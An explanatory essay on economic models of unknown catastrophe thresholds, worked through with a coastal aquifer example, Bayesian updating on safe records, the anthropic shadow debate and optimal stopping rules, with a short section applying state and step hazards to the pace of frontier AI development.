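# Unknown catastrophe thresholds: what can be learned by approaching them, and what this means for AI

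## What is an unknown catastrophe threshold?

An unknown catastrophe threshold is a level of some activity beyond which disaster follows, but which nobody knows in advance. For example, a fishing fleet can raise its catch every year until the stock collapses, and the world can keep burning coal until some part of the climate changes permanently. The people in charge know how far they have gone and that no disaster has happened yet, but they can't tell from this how much further they can safely go. Economists have modeled this problem mathematically since the 1970s, mostly for natural resources and pollution, and some now apply related models to artificial intelligence.

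### The aquifer

*Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) considers an aquifer, or underground body of fresh water, beside the sea. Rain refills it and farmers pump from it. The water table stays level if they pump only as much as the rain replaces, and falls if they pump more. If it falls to a certain depth, which the farmers don't know, seawater flows in and ruins the aquifer for good. Lowering the water table gives the farmers extra water now and lets more fresh water flow in each year afterwards, but it also makes the water more expensive to pump.

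Measure the fall of the water table in metres below a full aquifer. The present depth is the level, x, and the greatest depth the water table has ever reached is m. The two differ if the table once dropped and has since recovered. The threshold, X, is the depth at which the seawater comes in. (Tsur and Zemel's own equations follow the stock of water, which falls toward the threshold. Counting depth instead gives a level that rises toward it, and the mathematics is otherwise the same.)

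X is a fixed number determined by the geology, but the farmers don't know it. They have only a prior, F, which describes the probabilities they assign to its possible values before anyone starts pumping. F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies at depth x or shallower, and the density f(x) is the probability per metre around depth x. If a hydrologist thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20 metres, then f(x) is 0.05 per metre throughout that range, and F(10) is 0.5.

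The hazard, h, is the chance per unit of further advance that the threshold lies just ahead, given that nobody has met it yet:

h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x))

At ten metres, the hydrologist's hazard is 0.05 / 0.5, or one chance in ten per metre. A safe advance changes the farmers' beliefs by ruling out the locations they have passed, and dividing by 1 − F accounts for this.

This hazard is measured per metre, so the risk per year is the hazard multiplied by the speed at which the water table is falling. That speed depends on how far pumping exceeds the inflow of new water. Farmers who lower the water table by half a metre a year from a depth of ten metres run a risk of about 5 percent a year. If they pump only as much as flows in, the water table stops falling and they run no risk, however long they continue.

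Returning to a depth already visited also carries no risk, provided that crossing the threshold would have shown at once. Under that condition, all levels up to m form the safe region. The catastrophe is triggered when the threshold is crossed, and it occurs when the harm arrives. In Tsur and Zemel's aquifer, both happen at the same time, but in other cases the harm comes later. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) gives the example of the Greenland ice sheet, where past warming may already have triggered melting that nobody can yet detect.

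In these models, the catastrophe is irreversible, but changes in the level can be undone. If the farmers pump less, the water table rises again, but once the sea has come in, pumping less does not make the salt water fresh.

How much the farmers could lose depends on discounting, which means counting later income for less than present income. At a discount rate ρ of 5 percent a year, a steady income of $1 million a year for ever is worth 1 / 0.05, or $20 million, today. The damage, D, is the value lost if the catastrophe happens, compared with staying at the present level for good. A ruined aquifer yields nothing, so if the farmers could have drawn that steady income at their present depth, D is $20 million. Going a little deeper adds an expected loss of about h × D, here $2 million per metre, and the farmers have to decide whether the extra water is worth that much.

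### Is it safe to stand still?

Other models of catastrophe look similar but have no fixed threshold. Tsur and Zemel (2021), in *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, sort the literature by the uncertain conditions that trigger the event. Each model's implications for someone who stops advancing matter a great deal in practice.

In an unknown-threshold model, the threshold is fixed but its location is unknown, so staying at a level already reached is safe and only going further is risky. In a hazard-rate model, each level x carries some chance of catastrophe per unit of time, even if the level doesn't change. We write this chance as λ(x) to distinguish it from h. An example from Tsur and Zemel's *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* is an ecosystem that people have weakened by taking its water or land. Bad weather or disease may destroy it in any year, and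 this becomes more likely the weaker it is. Surviving one year at a given level doesn't guarantee surviving the next year at that level.

The early model of this kind is Cropper (1976), *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*. Society consumes nuclear energy, radioactive waste builds up and slowly decays, and disaster strikes whenever the stock of waste exceeds a critical amount. The critical amount is drawn afresh at every moment, independently of earlier draws, so it isn't a fixed threshold. Cropper meant this as real randomness in the world, and notes in a footnote that the planner therefore never has a reason to revise beliefs about it. The disaster ends when the waste falls back below the critical amount. Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, instead studied a permanent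 collapse whose risk stays level or rises as pollution becomes more concentrated.

Suppose now that the farmers, at a depth of ten metres, worry about "a 2 percent risk of ruin".

- If that is the chance that the next metre crosses a fixed threshold, fifty years at ten metres add no risk at all, and stopping there is safe.
- If it is the chance of ruin in each year at ten metres, fifty years there bring a 63 percent chance of ruin, and the farmers should consider letting the water table rise.

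Even the advice in the second line depends on shallower levels being less dangerous. If λ is the same at every depth, retreating does not make the farmers safer, and they may do better to pump faster. A constant yearly chance of losing everything has the same effect as adding that chance to the discount rate. With ρ at 5 percent and λ at 2 percent, the farmers discount at 7 percent, and the $1 million a year is worth about $14 million instead of $20 million. Water saved for later is also worth less, so they use more of it now.

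Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, describe both this impatience and an opposing incentive. Where λ rises with the level, people can lower the risk by holding back. Which incentive is stronger depends on how steeply λ rises and on what the catastrophe would destroy. When collapse is permanent, as in Clarke and Reed's model, the risk can lead to faster exploitation than if there were none. Tsur and Zemel attribute this to a loss that grows with the amount conserved. In their own unknown-threshold model, the best plan is always at least as cautious as it would be with no threshold.

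The two kinds of model also differ in where a well-managed resource ends up. With a hazard rate, the best plan moves the resource toward particular resting levels that do not depend on its history, whereas with an unknown threshold, the best plan is to stay put anywhere within a range of levels. If two villages have identical aquifers but one inherited a water table at eight metres and the other at twelve, both could be right to keep it at its current level.

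Researchers of both schools use a hazard rate in their equations, which makes these differences easy to miss. Liski and Salanié point out that one school assumes the rate and the other derives it from the prior F, so the two schools interpret the past in opposite ways. In the hazard-rate models they have in mind, the catastrophe is inevitable and people can only delay or soften it. In an unknown-threshold model, people who have had no catastrophe know for certain that they have not triggered one.

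The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risk, which accrues with time spent at a level, from step risk, which accrues with each advance to a new level. A hazard-rate model describes state risk, and an unknown-threshold model describes step risk. A real activity can carry both. For example, a coastal aquifer might have a fixed depth at which seawater enters and also face some chance each year of a storm surge that salts it regardless.

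### From a cake to the climate

The unknown-threshold model goes back to "How to Eat a Cake of Unknown Size", which the economist Murray Kemp published in 1976 in a book about international trade. Someone eats a cake without knowing its size and finds out only when none is left. The amount eaten so far is the level, and the size of the cake is the threshold.

Cropper, who knew Kemp's manuscript, took up much the same problem in the second half of the 1976 paper, so that both families of model appear there side by side. This time society is mining a reserve of unknown size, and running out is permanent. The uncertainty is now ignorance, and beliefs about the reserve do change as mining goes on, though Cropper shows that the best plan made at the start already allows for this. If C is the rate of consumption, the best plan satisfies

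(dC/dt) / C = [ −ρ + h × (U/U′ − C) ] / η

Here U is society's satisfaction from consuming C, U′ is the extra satisfaction from one more unit, and η measures how quickly that extra satisfaction shrinks as consumption grows. If everyone knew the size of the reserve, only −ρ/η would remain, and consumption would decline over time because people are impatient. Not knowing the size adds the term with h. In that term, U/U′ − C is the surplus that society would lose by running out, measured in units of the resource, and it is always positive in Cropper's model. The added term therefore shifts consumption toward the future, so planned consumption falls more slowly than with a known reserve and may rise.

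Cropper found, counterintuitively, that if society gives future generations full weight by setting the discount rate ρ to zero, planned consumption rises over time until the reserve is gone. Generations before that point receive more than they would have under a positive discount rate, and all later generations get nothing.

A person living off a cake can stop advancing only by going hungry, and the same is true of a society living off a mine. Tsur and Zemel added rain to the problem. Because new water flows into the aquifer, farmers can hold the water table steady and still draw an income forever, which makes stopping a serious alternative to going on. Rain also complicates the problem, because the water table can now rise as well as fall, so x and m can differ. Tsur and Zemel proved that at least one best plan moves in a single direction throughout. Farmers gain nothing by risking a deeper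 level and then, having survived, coming back up.

They soon applied the idea to other thresholds. In *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, Tsur and Zemel (1994) considered a river that supplies farms and also shelters a species, which dies out if people draw off too much water. The damage is limited because society incurs a fixed penalty for the extinction and can go on using the river. Their opening example is the Tellico dam in Tennessee, a $100 million project that was almost complete when a zoologist found a small fish, the snail darter, living in the water it would flood. The Supreme Court ruled against the dam. Congress later created a way to exempt it, and the dam went into service. People then found snail darters in other rivers, so the threshold for extinction was not where they had thought.

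In *Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996), the level is the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, and holding it steady means emitting only as much as nature removes. Tsur and Zemel state that the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much pollution would trigger the event, not from chance in the climate itself.

### Why the idea has come up in AI

Companies keep training more capable AI models, and some researchers fear that at some level of capability people would permanently lose control of one. Nobody knows where that level is, or whether there is one, and no such catastrophe has happened so far, which leaves AI developers in something like the farmers' position. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites Cropper, Clarke and Reed, and Tsur and Zemel as forerunners and divides the danger of AI in the same way, into a state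 hazard from having a model of a given capability in the world and a step hazard from training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. A pause in development removes the step hazard while it lasts but leaves the state hazard in place. Nobody has measured how much of the danger comes from each, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that each supplies half when development runs at full speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two competing firms, also includes a threshold, but there it marks the point where danger begins. Once the more capable firm's technology has passed it, disaster could strike at any moment, so two firms that stopped beyond that point would still be at risk.

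## What does having come this far safely show?

If the farmers have come this far safely, the threshold is not at any depth they have passed. Whether this should make them more or less worried about the next metre depends on what they believed before they began.

### How a safe advance changes the prior

Suppose the water table has fallen to m without trouble, and that the farmers would have noticed at once if it had crossed the threshold. They can then revise their prior in two steps.

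1. They set the probability of every location up to m to zero. The part of the prior beyond m remains, and it adds up to 1 − F(m).
2. They divide what remains by 1 − F(m), so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

The chance that a further advance of size s crosses the threshold is therefore

risk of the next step = [F(m + s) − F(m)] / [1 − F(m)]

For a very small step, this is the hazard h(m) multiplied by s.

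The procedure is a simple case of Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescaling the results so they add up to one. A safe arrival at 80 metres is impossible if the threshold is at 60, but certain if it is at 85 or 500. Arriving safely at 80 therefore doesn't change the relative odds of 85 and 500. If the farmers thought 85 twice as likely as 500 beforehand, they should still think so.

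Suppose a hydrologist thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 metres. The first 10-metre step then carries a risk of 10 percent. If the first 50 metres pass safely, only 50 metres remain where the threshold could be, so the next 10-metre step carries a risk of 20 percent. After 80 safe metres, the risk of the next such step is 50 percent.

The risk rises even though the rock is no more dangerous than before. If a hundred such aquifers had their thresholds spread evenly, ten in each ten-metre band, 80 would turn salty on the way down to 80 metres. Of the 20 left, ten would turn salty in the next ten metres. Every band contains ten thresholds, but fewer aquifers are still fresh when the water reaches the deeper bands. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) applies the same update to global temperature, so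 in its model each further degree of safe warming makes the next one riskier.

### Why the shape of the prior matters

The risk climbs so steeply here because the hydrologist is sure that the threshold lies somewhere before 100 metres. With other priors, the same safe record can leave the next step just as risky as the first, or make it much safer. Differentiating the hazard shows why. If f′ is the rate at which the density f changes with the level, and h′ the rate at which the hazard changes, then

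h′ / h = h + f′ / f

The first term on the right comes from rescaling and always raises the hazard. The second term is negative if the hydrologist thinks deeper thresholds are less likely than shallow ones. With a uniform prior, f′ is zero, so nothing offsets the rescaling and the hazard must rise.

With an exponential prior, the two terms cancel exactly. The chance that the threshold lies beyond x is then e^(−x/a), where a is the average location, and the hazard is 1/a at every level. If the average is 100 metres, the risk over the next ten metres is 9.5 percent whether farmers are at the start, at 50 metres or at 80 metres. Farmers with this prior learn nothing from a safe advance about the danger of the next one. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, single out the exponential case because the constant hazard lets them solve almost explicitly for the best plan. This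 convenience is no reason to think that real thresholds follow an exponential distribution.

A third hydrologist may not know even the rough scale of the threshold, and think it could as easily be at thousands of metres as at tens. A power-law prior can represent this, with the chance that the threshold lies beyond x metres equal to x^(−0.1) for x of 1 or more. The hazard is then 0.1/x, which falls as x increases. Lowering the water table by another 10 metres carries a risk of 6.7 percent starting from 10 metres, about 1 percent from 100 metres, and about 0.1 percent from 1,000 metres.

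With this prior, each further ten metres the farmers go is less risky than the last, but doubling the depth carries the same risk from any starting depth, about 6.7 percent (1 − 2^(−0.1)). Ten doublings in a row multiply the depth by about a thousand and carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe.

The following table gives the risk of the next ten metres under these priors and under two others in which the hydrologist assigns a 50% chance to there being no threshold.

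| Prior | Safe so far to 10 m | Safe so far to 50 m | Safe so far to 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100 m | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| Exponential, average 100 m | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Power law, x^(−0.1) | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Even chance of no threshold, otherwise uniform | 5.3% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Even chance of no threshold, otherwise exponential | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

At 80 metres, the first and third hydrologists have seen the same record, but their estimates of the risk in the next ten metres differ by a factor of more than forty. The probability of reaching 80 metres safely was 20 percent under the uniform prior and 65 percent under the power law, so farmers who trusted both equally at the start should now put about 76 percent on the power law. Averaged over both, the next ten metres carry a risk of about 13 percent, most of it from the remaining 24 percent chance that the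 uniform prior is right.

Advancing more metres safely would not settle the farmers' disagreement about what lies further down, because a safe advance leaves the relative odds of all deeper threshold locations unchanged. They would need other evidence, such as the geology of the coast or what has happened in similar aquifers. Their choice of prior also affects what they should do. Guillouet and Martimort compare priors by their hazard and find, under mild conditions, that a higher hazard at every level makes the future worth less and warrants more caution early on.

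### If there may be no threshold

Suppose a layer of solid rock might keep the sea out at any depth, in which case there is no threshold. The hydrologist gives this a 50% chance and spreads the other 50% evenly over thresholds from 0 to 100 metres. Of 200 such aquifers, 100 would have no threshold, and the other 100 would have thresholds spread evenly over that range, with ten aquifers in each ten-metre band.

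By 80 metres, 80 aquifers have turned salty and 120 are still fresh. Of these 120, 100 have no threshold, so the probability of "no threshold" has risen from 50 to 83 percent. The other 20 have a threshold ahead of them, so the chance that going all the way to 100 metres will end in ruin has fallen from 50 to 17 percent. But ten of those thresholds lie in the next ten metres, so the risk of the next step is 10 in 120, or 8.3 percent, up from 10 in 200, or 5 percent, for the first step.

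After 80 safe metres, a catastrophe is much less likely ever to happen, but the next ten metres are no safer than the first ten were, because all the remaining danger lies in the last 20 metres. The risk of the next step is highest at 90 metres, where it is 9.1 percent, and at 100 metres the danger is gone.

How wrong the slogan is again depends on the shape of the prior. If the hydrologist again gives a 50 percent chance that there is no threshold, but spreads the other 50 percent exponentially over the possible thresholds, the risk in the next ten metres falls from 4.8 percent at the start to 3.0 percent at 80 metres. The total danger has fallen too, and the farmers may take comfort from both changes.

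In practice, nobody has to decide whether a very distant threshold exists. Lemoine and Traeger point out that a chance that the threshold lies at a level people will never reach has the same effect as a chance that there is no threshold. For farmers who will never pump below 100 metres, a threshold at 500 metres makes no difference.

Survival can be a reason for more caution even when it is good news. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, crossing the threshold makes a catastrophe possible from then on, but nobody sees the crossing. Survival therefore proves less than it does for the farmers, though it still raises the probability that the threshold lies ahead. Caution can only prevent a crossing that has not yet happened, so this good news gives the planner more reason to be careful.

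### The anthropic shadow

Farmers who ruin an aquifer survive to find that the water has turned salty, but a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it. Some researchers have therefore concluded that a record free of such disasters should not reassure survivors, because they would find one however dangerous the past was. Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, gives a common version of the argument, that surviving the Cold War without a nuclear war is not evidence of anything.

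Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, set out the idea with a simple model. In a given period, a huge volcanic eruption happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Their example is an eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia, which may have left only about 1,000 people alive some 74,000 years ago. Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Of a hundred worlds like this, 50 have no eruption. The other 50 have one, and people survive in five of them. That leaves 55 worlds with people in them, of which only five have an eruption in their past. In general, the share is

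PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

which here is 1 in 11. The true chance is 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give no reliable estimate of events that would certainly wipe out humanity. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that nobody could have lived to discover.

They expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and giant solar flares, to the extent that they rely on traces found on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth is less affected. For example, astronomers can count nearby stars to estimate the chance that a passing star will disrupt the solar system, and that count doesn't depend on Earth having survived.

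Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest. The paper argues that they should still trust the frequency they find, because their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and this offsets the bias.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose that Q is still 0.1 and that people have records of eleven periods, one of which had an eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

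- If it is 1 in 2, people survive all eleven periods with a probability of 0.14 percent. If it is 1 in 11, they survive with a probability of 39 percent. Survival favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1.
- Among worlds that survive, 39 percent have exactly one eruption if the chance is 1 in 2, and about 10 percent do if it is 1 in 11. The record of one eruption therefore favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1.

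Taken together, the evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to 1. Seeing one head in eleven coin flips would favour a coin that lands heads 1 time in 11 over a fair coin by the same ratio. The shadow argument uses only the second comparison. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, as when someone judges a medical test result without asking how common the disease is.

### Is one's own survival evidence?

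The reply works only if survivors may count their own survival as evidence, which is the main point of disagreement. Selection can make survival uninformative. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. The researcher would have found ten centenarians even if the diet were bad for the heart. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

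To decide which case is closer to ours, Thomas imagines Jill, who studies Earth from a Mars where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have seen life on Earth end, so its survival is evidence for her that eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything Jill knows about its history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why, given what they both know, being Jack should be more likely under one eruption rate than another, so he concludes that they should reach the same estimate.

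*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) offers a more practical test. You pick one of two guns at random, point it at yourself and pull the trigger. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You survive, and must play a second round with either gun. If surviving were no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer keeping it. But players who always keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who always switch survive both about one time in 1,000. A player who wants to live therefore seems to have good reason to treat surviving the first round as evidence that they picked the safer gun.

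Crisford finds that the shadow argument works only with two further assumptions. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that some are sure to survive even if disasters are common. The second is that people should think of themselves as randomly picked from a group, which philosophers call a reference class, that includes only observers living at the same point in their planet's history. Under these assumptions, we should expect to find ourselves alive at this point whatever the rate of disasters. If the reference class also includes people who lived earlier, survival counts as evidence again and the bias disappears, but a separate puzzle called the doomsday argument arises. That argument holds that humanity will probably end soon, because otherwise we would be living unusually early in its history.

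Nobody has settled which reference class is correct. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), which is about life elsewhere in the universe, still treats the choice as a basic difficulty. Taylor argues that the shadow argument also fails under the self-sampling assumption, on which one reasons as a random member of a reference class. Thomas grants that the answer depends on the disputed question of when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Still, the narrow class the shadow argument needs is hard to define for the real world. Crisford asks whether it would contain observers 4.5 billion years into their planet's history, or 100,000 years after their species began to use language. Until someone gives a reason to choose one of these, the case for trusting the plain record is stronger.

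The choice can greatly change the result. Thomas examines a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Without any correction, humans' survival for about 200,000 years is a million times more likely if the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for the possibility that a species needs a long time before it can study its own past. If it needed the full 200,000 years, then under their correction human survival would provide no evidence about the risk. Thomas objects that the correction assumes humans survived long enough to become observers, which would have been very unlikely if the risk were high.

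### What the objection leaves alone

These disputes are about how often something happens. They matter for hazard-rate models, in which people use the past to estimate the chance λ, but they matter little for a fixed threshold.

Suppose we accept the objection and treat survival as guaranteed under any hypothesis that allows it. Thresholds up to 80 metres don't allow survival, so their probability is still zero. Thresholds beyond 80 metres guaranteed survival even without this assumption, so their relative odds don't change. The result is the same truncated prior the farmers started with, so the safe region is the same whatever one thinks about anthropic reasoning.

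The objection can still affect the total probability of a threshold if it is applied more coarsely. In the example with an even chance of no threshold, someone might treat "there is a threshold between 0 and 100 metres" as a single hypothesis. Survival to 80 metres is possible under that hypothesis, so they keep its probability at 50 percent and spread it over the last 20 metres. The next ten metres then carry a risk of 25 percent instead of 8.3 percent. The answer depends on how the hypotheses are grouped, which is a good reason to distrust the rule. But even this version rules out every depth already passed, and it makes the next step look more dangerous.

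An argument about particle colliders shows why the kind of danger matters when judging a safe record. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a collider might destroy the Earth by making empty space collapse into a different state. They found the risk negligible, because cosmic rays with far more energy than any machine can produce have been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record should not reassure us, since nobody would be here if one of those collisions had ended in disaster.

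If there is a fixed energy above which a collision always triggers the collapse, Hut and Rees are right. Natural collisions have already reached higher energies, so a collider that stays below those energies is safe. If instead each energetic collision has some tiny chance of triggering the collapse, the Earth's survival is evidence about a rate, and the dispute over the anthropic shadow applies. Even then, the correction may be small. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the bias by using the dates at which planets form, and estimated that such disasters are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas gets 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level from the Earth's survival, without correcting for the bias.

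A commenter on *Anthropically blind*, an essay that rejects the shadow argument, makes a similar distinction for colliders and AI. People are unsure at what scale these technologies become destructive, and the commenter doubts that they can learn anything about that scale from the shadow beyond the obvious.

Survival could also be misleading if past dangers left hidden damage. A comment on *A pin and a balloon*, an essay about whether a lucky past makes the present fragile, contrasts a tank with a plane. A tank that shells have missed in a dozen battles is as sound as any other tank, but a plane full of holes may still fly and be unable to land. The farmers are like the tank, because the effects of crossing the threshold would already have shown.

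A new technology may not have a long record. Ćirković and colleagues note that the deep past generally helps little in estimating man-made dangers, because nobody was doing the activities that cause them. People who take such an activity beyond any level reached before know which levels have been safe, but they have to rely on their prior to estimate the risk of the next step.

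## When should one stop advancing?

Farmers who have safely lowered the water table to ten metres can estimate the risk of lowering it to eleven. To decide whether to do so, they also need to know what they would gain and what they could lose. Tsur and Zemel showed how to weigh these against each other in their 1995 groundwater model. The logic is easier to see in a simpler problem that ignores the time taken to advance.

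### A toy example

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Someone who stops safely at level x receives B + x for good, where B is what they would have without advancing at all. Crossing the threshold destroys everything, including B. The chance of getting from 0 to x safely is 1 − x/100, so a plan to stop at x has an expected value of

(1 − x/100) × (B + x)

This is highest at x = (100 − B)/2.

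- If B is 0, the best stop is 50.
- If B is 60, the best stop is 20. The plan is worth 64 on average, slightly more than the 60 that person could have kept by staying at the start.
- If B is 100, the best plan is not to advance at all.

One more unit of advance always adds 1 to what the person receives. It also brings an expected loss of h(x) × D(x), the hazard multiplied by the damage. Here the hazard is 1/(100 − x) and the damage is B + x, so both grow as the person advances. The best place to stop is where

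marginal gain = h(x) × D(x)

The following table shows the comparison when B is 0.

| Level | Hazard | Damage | Expected loss from one more unit | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/80 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 40 | 1/60 | 40 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 50 | 1/50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 1/40 | 60 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 80 | 1/20 | 80 | 4 | 1 |

Now suppose someone has already reached 60 safely. Going past 50 was a mistake, but they should now stay at 60. Advancing one more unit would bring a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 1.5. If they went back to 50, they would permanently lose 10 and be no safer, since they already know that every level up to 60 is safe.

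The best plan can still be dangerous. When B is 0, a person who follows it perfectly has a 50 percent chance of ruin, which they accept because they start with nothing to lose.

### The groundwater model

In the toy example, each further unit is worth the same as the last. In Tsur and Zemel's model, its value depends on how the aquifer works. Let g be the amount of water the farmers pump each year and R(x) the amount that flows in when the water table is at depth x. If we measure water in units that each fill one metre of the aquifer, the water table falls at the rate

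dx/dt = g − R(x)

A full aquifer has no net inflow. Net inflow increases as the water table falls, but by less with each metre. The farmers get a benefit Y(g) from pumping g units of water a year, and each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Each unit costs C(x) to pump, and this cost stays the same or rises with depth. Their income for the year is therefore Y(g) − C(x)g, and it ends for good if the water table reaches the threshold. They want the pumping plan with the highest expected income over time, discounted at rate ρ.

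Farmers who keep the water table at depth x pump exactly R(x) a year. To test whether they should stay there, Tsur and Zemel compare this with a small deviation, in which the farmers pump slightly more than the inflow for a short time and then hold the water table steady a little further down. If there were no threshold, each metre of this would raise their yearly income by the equivalent of

L(x) = [ρ + R′(x)] × [Y′(R(x)) − C(x)] − C′(x) × R(x)

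Here R′, Y′ and C′ are the rates at which inflow, benefit and pumping cost change. The difference Y′ − C is the value of one more unit of water after paying to pump it. The farmers receive this value once for the water they take out by going deeper, which is worth as much as receiving ρ times that amount every year. They also receive it every year on the extra R′ units that flow in. The last term is the increase in their yearly pumping bill.

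The threshold adds an expected loss, which Tsur and Zemel call M:

M(x) = h(x) × [Y(R(x)) − C(x)R(x)]

M is the hazard multiplied by the yearly income the farmers would permanently lose. Dividing L and M by ρ turns these yearly amounts into present values, so L/ρ is the marginal gain and M/ρ is h(x) × D(x). Stopping where L equals M is therefore the same rule as in the toy example.

The farmers at ten metres earn $1 million a year, discount at 5 percent and face a hazard of one in ten per metre. Suppose another metre would give them $600,000 worth of water once and $50,000 worth of extra inflow every year, but add $20,000 a year to their pumping costs. L is $60,000 a year and M is $100,000 a year. In present values, going a metre deeper would bring them $1.2 million and cost them $2 million on average, so they should stop.

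### Why the best plan never turns back

This test compares staying put with going slightly deeper and stopping there. It would miss a better plan in which the farmers went deeper for a while and then came back up. Tsur and Zemel prove that no such plan exists by considering what happens when a plan passes through the same depth twice, once going down and once coming up.

Suppose first that the farmers let the water table rise through ten metres and later lower it through ten metres again. They learn nothing in between, because the water table reaches no new depths. They face the same choice both times, so if raising the water table was the better choice the first time, lowering it can't be better the second time.

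Suppose instead that they lower the water table through ten metres, reach fifteen, and then let it rise through ten again. They now know that everything down to fifteen metres is safe. When they first passed ten metres, they preferred a risky descent to letting the water table rise. The same descent is now free of risk, so it must be at least as good as before, while letting the water table rise is worth exactly what it was. They should therefore lower it again, so a plan in which they let it keep rising can't be the best one.

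If two plans tie for best, one of them may involve turning back. But the farmers can find an equally good plan without turning back, for example by choosing the lowest of the tied pumping rates at each depth.

The proof assumes that conditions stay the same over time. If the price of water doubled, farmers who had stopped might have good reason to go deeper. If conditions don't change, the farmers can decide at the outset where to stop and never need to revise the plan. Tsur and Zemel point out that the plan already accounts for what the farmers will learn on the way. For example, the farmers chose what to do at 30 metres on the assumption that they would have reached that depth safely.

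### Why there are many places to stop

Letting the water table rise carries no risk of crossing the threshold, so only L matters when the farmers consider retreating. They should retreat if L is negative, which means that the water table is so low that they would benefit from a shallower one even if there were no threshold. They should advance only if L is greater than M. Where L is positive but smaller than M, they gain nothing by moving in either direction, so every such depth is a resting point.

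If there were no threshold, M would be zero and the only resting point would be where L is zero. If the farmers knew where the threshold was, there would also be only one resting point, just short of the threshold if it lay in their way. An interval of resting points appears only when they don't know where the threshold is.

To show both ends of the interval, suppose costs in the toy example rise as the person advances, so that stopping at x yields x − x²/160. Without a threshold, they should go to 80, where another unit adds nothing. If the threshold may lie anywhere from 0 to 100, they should stop at 40, where another unit adds 0.5 and carries an expected loss of 0.5 (a hazard of 1/60 times damage of 30). The resting interval therefore runs from 40 to 80.

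Liski and Salanié prove the same result under weaker assumptions. Their version covers other activities whose level can rise or fall, and catastrophes in which people don't lose everything.

- If they are below the interval, they should advance to its lower edge and stop there. In the toy example, someone at 10 should go to 40.
- If they are inside the interval, they should stay. Someone at 60 should remain at 60.
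- If they are above the interval, they should retreat to its upper edge. Someone at 90 should go back to 80.

The person already knows that 90 is safe, and goes back to 80 only because it has a higher payoff.

The decision to stop also depends on whether someone has been further than they are now. Someone at 45 who once reached 60 can return to 60 without risk, and should do so and then stop. Someone at 10 who once reached 30 can return to 30 safely, but has to take a risk to go on to 40.

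In an ordinary model of a renewable resource, the effects of a temporary shock wear off because the best plan leads back to the same resting level. With an unknown threshold, the effects can be permanent. Suppose the farmers have stopped at 40 metres when a drought forces them to pump more, and the water table falls to 55 without disaster. When the rain returns, they have no reason to bring it back up to 40. Tsur and Zemel call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Because of it, an outsider can't judge how cautious people are by where they have stopped.

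### How large is the interval?

Tsur and Zemel calculate the size of the resting interval in a simple case where pumping costs the same at every depth, inflow rises steadily as the water table falls, and the hazard is constant. Let one unit of depth be the distance from a full aquifer to the point where farmers would stop if there were no threshold. With a hazard of 2 per unit and Tsur and Zemel's discount rate, farmers who start with a full aquifer should stop after 0.59 units. The resting interval therefore covers about 41 percent of the distance they would lower the water table if there were no threshold.

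This is much more cautious, but the farmers still run a 69 percent risk of ruin on the way to 0.59, compared with 86 percent if they went the whole distance. As in the toy example with B at 0, they start with little to lose, because a full aquifer takes in no water and so provides no lasting income.

The farmers also approach their stopping point ever more slowly, as pumping falls toward the rate of inflow, and never quite reach it. Tsur and Zemel (2002) note in *Endangered aquifers* that, as a result, if the threshold lies beyond the stopping point, the farmers will know that their current depth is safe but never find out whether the depth they are heading for is safe too.

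### When the next step is misleading

Comparing the gain from one more step with its expected loss can fail as a stopping rule if the hazard falls as the level rises. Liski and Salanié exclude this case by assuming that the hazard never falls. But it falls under the power-law prior described earlier, where the chance that the threshold lies beyond x is x^(−0.1).

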